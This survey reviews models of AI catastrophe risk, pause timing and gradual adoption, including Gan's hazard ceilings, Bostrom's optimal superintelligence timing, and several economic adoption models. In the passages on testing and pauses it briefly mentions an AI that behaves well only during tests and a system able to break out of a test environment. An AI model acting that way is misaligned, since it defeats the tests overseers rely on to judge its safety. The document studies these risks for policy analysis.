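One percent a month is a very permissive limit. The group compares it with American aviation rules, which allow at most one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. It chose a high figure because it doubts that companies could achieve a much lower one during rapid progress.

### Eighteen months at full speed

Gan turns these proposals into a numerical scenario. It begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project.

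The developer's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the developer uses half of it for building better models, 5 percent for safety research and the rest for customers. Better models also speed up the research that produces the next ones, so by the end research is 28 times as fast as at the beginning.

The hazard rate rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month, about 250 times as high, because each unit of new capability becomes nine times as dangerous and the developer gains capability 28 times as fast. If the final rate lasted for a whole month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be about 70 percent. Capability reaches its halfway point at month 15.1, and three quarters of the total danger falls in roughly the next three months. This concentration partly reflects Gan's assumption that three quarters of the hazard lies in the upper half of the capability range.

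To estimate what safety research might achieve, Gan starts from another AI Futures Project estimate, that a system of risk assessments could lower the probability from 75 to about 40 percent. He treats the assessments as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share. A 75 percent probability corresponds to an H of 1.386, and 40 percent to 0.511. The pause itself adds 0.018, so the knowledge gained has to reduce the 1.386 to 0.493. This requires each month of research to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard, a rate Gan calls the fitted productivity.

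He then imposes a ceiling of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. At full speed, the developer exceeds it at month 13.1. He also requires that each level of capability arrive no more than 12 months late, because a foreign rival could otherwise take the lead.

Keeping both promises requires a minimum amount of safety knowledge. Without any, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month, or 57 times the ceiling. To get below the ceiling, researchers must halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task 17.2 months. That is 57 percent of the 30 months the deadline allows (18 at full speed plus 12 of delay), so no rule can keep both promises if research is less than 57 percent as productive as the fitted value. This threshold is optimistic because it leaves no computing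 power for building the models.

### Learn, then replay

Gan proposes a policy that gets close to that limit. For the first 12 months, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research and does not improve its models. It then follows the original 18-month development path, one year late.

The policy is practical because computing power has quadrupled by the time development resumes, so the developer can reproduce the original pace with one eighth of its computing power instead of half. The other seven eighths go to safety research until the period ends at month 30. The hazard reaches the ceiling only at the last step.

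The policy works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the fitted value. At exactly 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 8 percent. Gan compares this with a 75 percent chance at full speed, but that figure assumes the fitted productivity. With research at 69 percent of the fitted value and the same underlying hazards, the risk at full speed would be higher than 75 percent, since it reaches 93.5 percent at half the fitted value. The comparison therefore understates how much the policy reduces risk within the model.

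Because of the delay, customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received from AI services over five years, including all of it in the first two years, since they get no service until month 30. Gan measures this value from the amount and quality of service, so it does not count the lives that AI might have saved in the meantime. Better evidence about productivity would reduce the loss. If the regulator knew that productivity was at least the fitted value, the developer could learn for only 7.5 months and serve some customers during the replay. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent over five years, and the risk would still be about 8 percent.

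The total risk is only 8 percent because early research keeps the hazard far below the ceiling for most of the period. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months, the cumulative hazard H would be 1.476 and the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. A regulator who wants a low total risk should therefore limit the cumulative hazard as well as the monthly rate.

### Whether to slow down early or late

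The AI Futures Project would rather gain time late in the period, because the danger is higher then and the more capable AI systems could help with safety research. But Gan calculates that an early pause is better in most cases.

To value an extra month of waiting, he multiplies the hazard still ahead by the share of it that a month of research removes, then subtracts the hazard of keeping the current model in use. At the start, a month saves 0.117 of H, because the current model is fairly safe and nearly all the danger is still to come. By month 15.9 the value has fallen below zero, because the current model is now so dangerous that waiting adds more hazard than the research removes.

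A later pause could be better if stronger models make safety research more productive, or if lessons from weak models don't apply to strong ones. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause. If research productivity triples over the period, the best starting date is still month 0. If half of all safety knowledge is also lost as capability grows, the best start moves to month 9.2. Pausing then lowers the risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause. The gain is small, but AI that could do most safety research by itself might raise productivity much more than threefold. The disagreement therefore depends on how much advanced AI would help, which nobody has yet measured.

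The choice of rule also affects the probability of catastrophe. Each rule in the table below delays development by at most 12 months, and the figures are percentage-point changes from a starting probability of 75 percent.

| Rule | Research at the fitted productivity | Research a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | −58.6 | −15.3 |
| Pause, with freed computing power going to safety research | −54.8 | −20.8 |
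| Pause, with all computing power serving customers | −12.3 | −6.4 |
| Ceiling on the monthly hazard | −10.5 | +24.5 |
| Older models for AI research | −6.8 | +12.1 |

The last two rules slow development mainly near the end, when the models in use are already dangerous. If safety research is weak, society spends extra months with those models and gains little protection. The poor result for the ceiling applies to a developer that slows down only after reaching the limit. A developer that learns first and then replays can also stay under a ceiling, at much lower risk.

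When safety research achieves nothing, Gan's model behaves much like the simple world of Trammell and Aschenbrenner. Minimum shares then raise the risk by 5.4 points, and the rule on older models raises it by 16.8. But a 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the developer later passes through the dangerous levels faster. A pause that begins at month 15 raises the risk by 7.7 points. The benefit of the early pause depends on ζ being 1 for step hazard, and it could disappear if rapid catching up makes each advance more dangerous.

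### Where the numbers come from

The 75 percent figure is a judgement, which the AI Futures Project gives "for the sake of example". The project says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of making AI safe. Many forecasters and surveyed researchers give much lower figures, though often for different events and periods.

Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, lowering the ceiling in proportion each time. The minimum productivities stayed at 0.57 for any rule and 0.69 for learning and replaying. He does not report the risk that remains after the policy in these reruns, but it can be calculated from the 75 percent case because every hazard shrinks by the same factor.

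| Risk at full speed | Matching ceiling per month | Approximate risk after learning and replaying | Loss of five-year service value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0492 | 8% | 13% |
| 25% | 0.0102 | 1.7% | 13% |
| 10% | 0.0037 | 0.6% | 13% |
| 5% | 0.0018 | 0.3% | 13% |

Someone who doubts the 75 percent can therefore still accept the calculation of what is feasible. But whether the policy is worth the loss to customers does depend on that figure. Customers lose the same 13 percent in every row, while the policy removes at least 67 percentage points of risk in the first row and fewer than 5 in the last.

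The productivity of safety research is less well supported than the 75 percent figure, because nobody has measured how much a given amount of research reduces the hazard. The fitted value comes from translating one guess, the fall from 75 to 40 percent, into a pause that the AI Futures Project did not describe. An experiment might show that a new training method halves some kind of misbehaviour in today's models. It would be much harder to show that the method also halves the chance of losing control of a far more capable model. If half of safety knowledge is lost along the way, the policy of learning and replaying requires a productivity of 1.07 times the fitted value, so it fails at the fitted value.

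Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the period, which could happen if, for example, the final AI is still under control and can help make its successors safe. He tests a version in which the final AI remains dangerous for some time, keeping the total risk at full speed at 75 percent. The ceiling then lowers the risk by 52 percentage points instead of 10.5, because safety research done late in the period also reduces the risk in the years that follow. A ranking of the rules that ignores those years could be wrong.

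The model represents rivals only as a fixed limit of 12 months. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, since Chinese developers learn from American models. If a rival needed only six months, the same ceiling would require a productivity of at least 17.2/24, or 0.72 of the fitted value, and learning for a full year would miss the deadline. The 8 percent also excludes the risk that a rival causes a catastrophe.

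The length of the period affects the loss of service value more than the feasibility. When Gan doubles the time at full speed to 36 months, the minimum productivity for learning and replaying falls from 0.69 to 0.59, but the loss of five-year service value rises from 13 to 43 percent. Customers would have to wait until month 48.

### Extending the model to hospitals and grids

Gan models loss of control over the most advanced AI. He leaves out hospitals, power grids and the people who run them, so his 8 percent is not an estimate of total risk.

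A model of the handover would need a second speed, the speed at which operators come to depend on AI, because dependence can grow even while development is paused. During a pause, a hospital could keep giving more work to the models it already had. That might be safer than adopting a new model every few months, because staff would have time to learn one system's faults, but the hospital could also lose its ability to operate without AI. The state hazard for each sector should therefore depend on both the capability of AI and the sector's dependence on it. Early risks such as cyberattacks would need a separate term that does not depend on adoption.

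Safety knowledge would also have to include what operators learn from drills, near misses and small failures, not just laboratory research. Some of what they learn in one hospital may not help in another. Operators can lose this knowledge when experienced staff leave, so S could fall even if AI capability stayed the same. A common-cause failure would need its own hazard and an estimate of the damage in each sector.

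The accounts would also need to continue after an accident. Gan's model stops at a catastrophe, but after a blackout, engineers restore power and the grid remains at risk of another. They may also change the system in response, which would lower the later hazard.

Finally, the model would have to include the background hazard. If a well-tested AI system would cut a grid's blackout hazard from 0.0015 to 0.0010 a month, each year of delay adds 12 × 0.0005, or 0.006, to H. The delay lowers the blackout risk only if tests and drills during that year remove more than 0.006 from the hazard that accumulates after the handover.

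## Models that weigh risk against the cost of waiting

A year of delay gives researchers time to make AI safer, but during that year people die from diseases and accidents that better AI might have prevented. Gan's work on ceilings and deadlines leaves those deaths out, while Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, treats them as the main harm of waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligent AI could reverse ageing and cure the diseases that kill most of them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in an operation but will certainly die without one.

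Bostrom uses a person-affecting standard, which counts only the interests of people alive now. By this standard, human extinction would deprive about eight billion people of the rest of their lives. An impersonal standard also counts everyone who might be born later, which makes the same probability of extinction matter far more. Bostrom treats the person-affecting standard as one part of a fuller moral view, without claiming that it is correct, and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work.

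### Launching now or never

The simplest version of his model has two options: launch superintelligence today or never build it. Without it, people alive now have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

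(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97.1 percent. If success raises people's remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit falls to 33.3 percent. Both limits rise if life also gets better, to 98.6 and 66.7 percent when a year after the launch is worth two years now.

Leaving quality aside, the highest acceptable risk of killing everyone is 1 − m1/m0, where m0 is the yearly death rate before the launch and m1 is the rate after a successful one. A system that helped hospitals prevent one death in a hundred would lower the death rate to 0.99 × m0, so the limit would be 1 percent. The 97.1 percent figure therefore depends on AI defeating ageing, and AI could run every hospital and power grid very well without doing that.

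### When waiting stops paying

Developers can also launch later, when the system is safer. Let p(t) be the probability that a launch at time t kills everyone. The average number of years that people alive now can expect is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p(t))/m1

The first term is the life people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times life expectancy afterwards. At the best launch date, waiting slightly longer neither raises nor lowers E. Setting the derivative to zero gives

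−p′ + m1 = m0(1 − p)

where p′ is the rate at which the launch risk changes, which is negative while safety improves. The left side is the gain from waiting: a safer launch, plus a small term for the ordinary life people live in the meantime. The right side is the loss, which is the chance that a person dies just before a launch that would have succeeded.

Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its current value each year. At first, each year of waiting gains 30.5 years of life expectancy and loses 28. The gain then shrinks because a tenth of a smaller risk is a smaller improvement, while the loss grows because the launch is more likely to succeed. The two are equal when the risk reaches about 18.6 percent, after 8.1 months, which matches the wait in Bostrom's table.

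The exact launch date makes very little difference to life expectancy, however. By the same formula, launching at once gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Compared with that, waiting 8.1 months adds less than one year, and waiting two years subtracts about two years. Over those two years, the risk of extinction falls from 20 to 16.2 percent. Anyone with a further reason to avoid extinction could therefore wait two years with almost no loss of life expectancy.

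Bostrom also considers people who value years in the distant future less. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years, and their present 40 years are worth about 18. A successful launch is then worth less than twice what people put at risk, instead of 35 times as much, so they have reason to be more careful. The wait in the example grows from 8.1 months to 2.6 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to about 44 percent.

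The speed of safety research has a less obvious effect on the wait. The table below gives Bostrom's waits without discounting, and its second column follows from his formula.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
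| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, the best wait is short both when safety improves very quickly and when it improves very slowly, but the launch is riskier in the slow case. With very fast progress, researchers soon finish most of the useful work, so waiting longer adds little safety. With very slow progress, launching at a 50 percent risk of extinction is optimal in the model, because the people it counts would otherwise die of other causes before the risk fell much further.

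### A short pause before full use

The calculations so far assume a constant rate of safety progress. Bostrom expects the rate to jump once developers have a finished system that they can study, test in confinement and use as a research assistant. Before then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. In his illustration, the risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after the capability arrives, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for the five years after that, and 2 percent a year from then on. The risk therefore falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years, then by less than a quarter of what remains over the next five.

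This is why he favours a short pause after developers reach the capability and before they put it into full use. In one scenario, the capability is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. The best pause is 9.4 months if the risk today is 20 percent, 1.3 years if it is 50 percent and 2.2 years if it is 80 percent. These figures assume a 3 percent discount rate, that life becomes twice as good after the launch, and some reluctance to gamble with one's lifespan. Bostrom's motto for moving fast and then pausing is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the developers could also choose how fast to reach the capability, those facing a 50 percent risk would do best to reach it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

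Gan found that an early pause is usually better, because knowledge gained from weak models protects people for longer. Bostrom reaches the opposite conclusion because he assumes that research on the finished system is far more productive, which nobody has measured. In his model, all the danger from the new AI also comes at launch, although a system that can break out of a test environment is already dangerous during the pause. He does consider a world that becomes more dangerous in general as AI nears this level, for instance because more groups can make biological weapons. If the ordinary death rate doubles during the pause, the best pause in one high-risk case shrinks from 6.3 to 2.6 years.

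Developers can also use the pause to find out how dangerous the system is. In another version of the model, nobody knows the risk at the start, and seven values from 1 to 99 percent are equally likely. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth, and the system's chance of failing equals its actual risk. Just before the first test, the possible risks average 40 percent. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers this average to about 24 percent and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. The developers then launch sooner after passes and later after failures, instead of fixing a date in advance.

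In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, testing lengthened the average wait before launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowered the risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortened the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raised the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Testing was worthwhile in both scenarios, because the benefit of launching earlier in the second outweighed the added risk. But an AI that behaves well only during tests would pass far more often than the model assumes, so a pass would be much weaker evidence of safety. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

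### If the survival of humanity comes first

Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with an earlier and simpler model, which asks when to launch if the goal is for humanity to survive. Let λ be the background hazard of extinction from causes other than AI. The chance that humanity lasts until the launch and then survives it is e^(−λt) × (1 − p), and this is highest when

−p′/(1 − p) = λ

People should therefore wait for as long as safety work raises the chance of success by a larger percentage each year than the background hazard takes away.

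Suppose again that the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and that the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, close to what Ord's estimates imply for dangers other than AI. Waiting is then worthwhile until the launch risk falls to 0.94 percent, which takes 29 years. Bostrom's model gives a wait of 8.1 months for the same AI and safety research. Nearly all of the difference arises because his model uses the rate at which individuals die, 2.5 percent a year, while this one uses the rate at which humanity might die out.

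Few people hold either standard in its pure form. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter reran Bostrom's model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the 20 percent example, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months, which would lower the launch risk to about 6 percent and still leave them a life expectancy of about 1,008 years. If they gave up half their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's table. The rerun also revealed a misprint in that table, which gives a wait of 14.3 years for a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, when the formula gives 31.4.

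The participants disagreed about how much people actually care about later generations. One critic argued that, under the person-affecting standard, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. He also pointed out that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Another participant replied that birth rates are falling around the world, and that people in one survey did not find human extinction uniquely bad when researchers asked them plainly. Bostrom noted that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on such long-term problems.

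This evidence suggests that concern for later generations is limited. In the rerun, however, limited concern is enough to lengthen the wait from months to a decade, so the strict person-affecting result is a poor guide for anyone who cares even moderately about what happens after their death.

### When people would rather be safe than richer

AI could also make people richer, and the economist Charles Jones (2024) studied how much extinction risk that would justify. In *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden (2024) explains that Jones imagines a society that can switch AI on for as long as it likes and then switch it off for good. While AI is on, the economy grows unusually fast and society faces a constant yearly risk of extinction. Both stop when AI is switched off.

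Suppose one more year with AI raises consumption by a fraction g and carries a risk δ of losing everything, and a year of life is worth V times what a person consumes in it. The extra year is worthwhile as long as g is greater than δ × V. V rises as people get richer because they value further consumption less, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Society should therefore switch AI off when V reaches g/δ.

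How long society should keep using AI depends heavily on how fast V rises. In a hypothetical case, AI adds 8 percent a year to consumption and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. V starts at 5, and society should stop using AI when V reaches 8.

| How extra consumption loses value | Time with AI on | Growth in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds the same satisfaction | 37.5 years | 20-fold | 31% |
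| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | 5 years | 1.5-fold | 5% |

Two people who agree on how much growth AI will bring and how dangerous it is could still disagree by decades about when to stop. Studying AI could not settle their disagreement, which is about how much people gain from becoming several times richer than anyone is now.

According to Bostrom's summary, people in Jones's model accept a much higher total risk if AI lowers mortality. Extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra purchases do, so someone who has no use for more money may still want to live longer. Under the rule for launching now or never, a person would accept up to a 50 percent risk of death to double their remaining life expectancy. Houlden's extensions add safety improvements during a pause and economic growth that doesn't come from AI. That growth reduces the loss from switching AI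 off.

Jones (2025) asked how much of its income a society should spend on reducing the risk. A society that values survival highly compared with extra consumption should spend more, provided the money makes AI safer.

How much risk is justified in critical operations therefore depends on why AI is used. A utility that adopts AI to cut costs lets the public consume a little more, which would justify very little risk of catastrophe in a rich country. A hospital that adopts AI to prevent deaths can justify more risk, in proportion to the number of deaths it prevents.

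### Who takes the risk and who benefits

Bostrom notes that one can also read p as the expected share of people a launch kills. Almost everyone would call it mass murder to go ahead with a launch certain to kill 97 percent of humanity and let the other 3 percent live 1,400 years. Under this reading, that launch would pass his simplest test, since 0.03 × 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40.

A defender can reply that a shared risk is different, because everyone has the same chance of living and nobody is singled out to die for the others. That is a real moral difference, but the formula does not account for it. Bostrom also says that the 97.1 percent comes from a deliberately simple model and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Later versions of his model favor more caution. Discounting has the largest effect, while his middle estimate of how strongly people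 dislike gambling with their lifespans would lower the 97.1 percent only to about 93 percent.

Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, raised a related objection in the online discussion. He argued that in a real operation the patient's own wishes count, including wishes about their children or the kind of world they want to live in, whereas in Bostrom's comparison a planner adds up life-years and decides for everyone. Bostrom answered that one can study the consequences of a choice without saying who should make it. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it means the calculation gives no developer the right to take the risk on everyone else's behalf.

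The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the example with a 20 percent risk, someone who can expect ten more years would gain from an immediate launch, while someone who can expect sixty should prefer to wait about four years. Bostrom argues that a policy that prioritises the worst-off should favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor tend to have less time to wait and less to lose. Someone who thinks seventy years is a full life would reach the opposite conclusion, since the young would then have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that old age is unattractive now mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove.

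### What else could change the answer

Ordinary medicine might supply some of the benefit without superintelligence. If it doubled remaining life expectancy from 40 to 80 years, the wait in the 20 percent example would grow from 8.1 months to 6.6 years. Bostrom tests a much larger improvement, in which death rates fall to the level of healthy 20-year-olds before the launch. In one scenario with an 80 percent starting risk, this lengthens the best pause from 6.3 to 18 years.

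One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely progress in treating ageing is, although it is the main alternative way to save the same people. The complaint is reasonable, because treatments arriving a few years earlier or later would change his recommended waits. In reply to a different comment, about preserving people's bodies for later revival, Bostrom wrote that research on ageing has been slow and that expensive treatments might have little effect worldwide. He thought that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, and he saw this as another reason to pause late.

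The size of the benefit from a successful launch is just as uncertain. If success added only 20 years of life, it would be better to wait until the risk fell to 6.4 percent, which would take almost 11 years from a starting risk of 20 percent.

The model also treats death as the worst outcome. Another commenter argued that a few powerful people might control superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If many people would find that worse than dying, the acceptable risk is lower than the formulas imply. But Bostrom points out that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, which would raise the acceptable probability of building such an AI.

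Finally, AI may improve and spread in many small steps rather than through a single launch of superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges this, and says he uses one launch date because it makes the tradeoff easier to see. He expects the same considerations to apply to gradual deployment, and they do apply to each step. A hospital, for example, can compare the deaths that using AI would prevent this year with the danger that another year of testing would remove. But a model with one irreversible launch cannot represent how gradual adoption lets people learn from mistakes in one sector before adopting AI in the next, or how it can leave them unable to go back.

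### A ban, a pause or no delay

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want the longest delay. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure behind it and on research into better algorithms. They think human extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Their proposed treaty has no end date, although Bostrom thinks they would accept superintelligence after a very long delay.

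In Bostrom's basic model, a 99 percent risk leads to a permanent ban only if safety research achieves nothing. If research lowers the risk by 1 percent a year, the best wait is 35.5 years, after which the risk is 69 percent. If it lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 15.9 years, and the remaining risk is 19 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares would be unlikely to accept a launch at either level. Their position makes more sense under the impersonal standard, which requires a launch to be far safer.

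Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 for slowing the development of the most advanced AI to gain an extra year or two. That is close to the optimal delay in Bostrom's models under a wide range of assumptions. How much the extra time reduces risk depends on when it comes and how developers use it. In the example with steady progress, two years lower a 20 percent risk to 16.2 percent. In Bostrom's illustration, the first 1.3 years of research on a finished system would lower the same risk to about 10.5 percent.

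People who oppose any delay can argue that some people would die during it whom AI would have saved. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 124 million people die in two years, and AI could have prevented anything from a small fraction to most of those deaths.

The practical case against delay is easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on a cure for ageing. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. Developers could move to countries with weaker rules, or governments could exempt military projects, which are harder for the public to oversee. Computer chips could keep improving during the pause, leading to a sudden and more dangerous jump in AI capabilities when it ended. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to accept another. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes.

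The danger of a pause depends partly on who imposes it. Bostrom sees the fewest problems when a leading developer uses its lead for safety work, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks the present lead is only a few months, shorter than many of the pauses in his tables. A government could impose a longer pause but would be more likely to keep it in place too long. A worldwide ban would need strict enforcement everywhere, or development would continue in the countries least willing to cooperate. He also suggests a more limited agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

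## Models of gradual adoption when harms are learned along the way

Bostrom's model has a single launch for the whole world, but most decisions about AI in critical operations are smaller. A hospital group decides whether to use AI for emergency triage this year, and a grid operator decides whether to let an agent control voltage. One can go ahead while the other waits and watches. Economists have modelled the choice between adopting and waiting in several ways, and they disagree about whether a decision-maker learns anything by waiting.

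### What a pilot is worth

Suppose a group of ten similar hospitals is considering an AI system that decides which emergency patients doctors see first. If all ten used it, there is an 80 percent chance that it would save 20 lives a year and a 20 percent chance that a hidden flaw would cause 40 extra deaths a year. The group can install it everywhere now or try it in one hospital for a year first. Assume for now that a year of use reveals any flaw, whether in one hospital or in ten. The table shows the expected number of lives saved over ten years.

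| | Hospitals can switch back at once | Switching back takes five more years |
|---|---|---|
| Install everywhere now | 152 | 112 |
| One-year pilot first | 145 | 141 |

If the hospitals can switch back at once, they should install the system now, because a flaw would do harm for only one year. If switching back takes five years, perhaps because experienced triage nurses have left, running the pilot first saves 29 more lives than installing now. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". In this example, it outweighs the harm from delay whenever switching back would take more than a year.

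A pilot at one hospital may involve too few patients for anyone to notice the flaw. In that case, the group installs the system everywhere a year late and discovers the flaw a year after that. If switching back takes five years, the expected number of lives saved is only 97, fewer than with immediate adoption. The pilot is worthwhile only if it has at least a 35 percent chance of revealing a flaw.

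### Sector by sector

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends this choice to a whole economy. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back to the old one. The damage is greater when the new technology is more capable, because people can do more harm by misusing it.

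Society learns from the passing of time alone. Let μ be the probability that a disaster is still to come, and λ the hazard rate if one is coming. By Bayes' rule, each year without a disaster lowers μ:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Let η be the chance that a sector cannot switch back. The sector should adopt when its extra output this year exceeds μ × λ × η × the loss from being stuck. That loss includes the damage and the output the sector could have produced with the old technology. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should therefore adopt first.

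In their numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. The table shows the results of their formula for two rates of improvement in the new technology.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still to come | Sectors that should have adopted (2.6% a year) | Sectors that should have adopted (3.8% a year) |
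|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption speeds up because a sector's expected loss is roughly the chance of disaster times the damage. When the chance halves, sectors with up to about twice the damage become safe enough to adopt AI. Raising the limit from two units of damage to four adds many more sectors than raising it from one to two.

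A technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly. Its potential damage also grows faster, and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses only a small part of them. This result holds only if the damage would exceed the technology's output. In sectors where the damage would be smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

The dates are not forecasts. In the slower case, no sector adopts for about 18 years, partly because the example starts both technologies at the same quality, so the new one offers almost no benefit at first. A hospital considering AI that already outperforms its staff would have a reason to start much earlier. The model also adds up damage sector by sector, which leaves out the extra harm when a power failure also disables hospitals.

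### Why firms go too fast

A utility whose AI causes a blackout pays for repairs and lost sales, but its customers bear most of the harm. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each firm uses the same decision rule as society but counts only the damage it would suffer itself. In one illustration, the firm's damage is the square root of society's, so firms in a sector that would do four units of damage to society count only two. After 30 years in the slower case, the social optimum is for 29 percent of sectors to have adopted the technology, but by the model's formula about 92 percent would have.

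Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. The sector most dangerous to the public could be among the first to adopt if a disaster there would cost the firm very little. A separate tax for each sector could correct both problems, but the regulator would need to know how much damage a disaster would do in each. A single tax for all sectors slows adoption without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors adopt freely and the others may not use the technology until a set date. They prove that some version of this rule is better than no regulation, though a regulator would still have to find that version.

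### When only use reveals the harm

The economist Joshua Gans (not the Gan whose model of risk ceilings came earlier) argues in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) that learning about harms is often a reason to adopt AI faster. He thinks many harms appear only when people use AI, so a regulator who slows adoption also delays the evidence of those harms.

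Gans (2024), a draft of the same article, uses a model with two periods. The chance that a harm shows up in the first period equals the share of users who have adopted AI. In the alternative, which Gans calls "lab learning", a lab finds harm with a fixed probability even if nobody has adopted AI. In the hypothetical case below, each unit of adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, also does damage of 4. Both periods count equally, and the lab has a 50% chance of finding harm. The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period. The figures are calculated from the draft's payoffs because two of its printed formulas contain algebra errors.

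| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If the probability of harm is 27 percent, the expected damage is 1.08, slightly more than the benefit, so nobody should adopt if nothing can be learned about the harm. If use is the only way to learn, 45 percent of users should still adopt, even if they can't reverse the decision, because good news would justify adoption by everyone in the second period. If a lab can find the harm, everyone should wait for its results.

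The disagreement is therefore about whether evidence of harm arrives while adoption is on hold. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it does, because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They acknowledge that people might also learn from early use, but leave that for later work. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* in Economic Policy, Gans thinks a pause makes sense only if people learn about the harms during it.

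Some harms better fit the assumption that testing before adoption reveals them, and others the assumption that use reveals them. A hospital can test a scan-reading program on old scans whose diagnoses it already knows, so it makes sense to wait for the results. Old scans can't show whether its radiologists will lose their skill after three years of relying on the program. A small, reversible deployment can reveal that loss, but it may not reveal a shared fault in many utilities' software, which might stay hidden until many of them use it at once.

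Learning from use is a poor strategy for catastrophes because the first evidence may be the catastrophe itself. In the reversible case of Gans's model, if the damage were 1,000 times the benefit, full adoption would be justified only when the chance of harm was below about 0.2 percent. The limit would be even lower for a catastrophe because it is irreversible. Gans's article mainly concerns lesser harms such as misinformation and job losses.

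A limited trial combines both kinds of learning. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that the regulator first decide whether to release a system immediately or test it in a limited trial. If there is a trial, the regulator then uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. They argue that taxes on harm cannot achieve the best outcome, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what each developer expects.

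### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model learning from both use and waiting. A firm chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date and can never scale it back. Information can grow with both scale and time, so some side effects may appear only after wide use and a long wait. The firm may know more than the regulator, who does not know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants.

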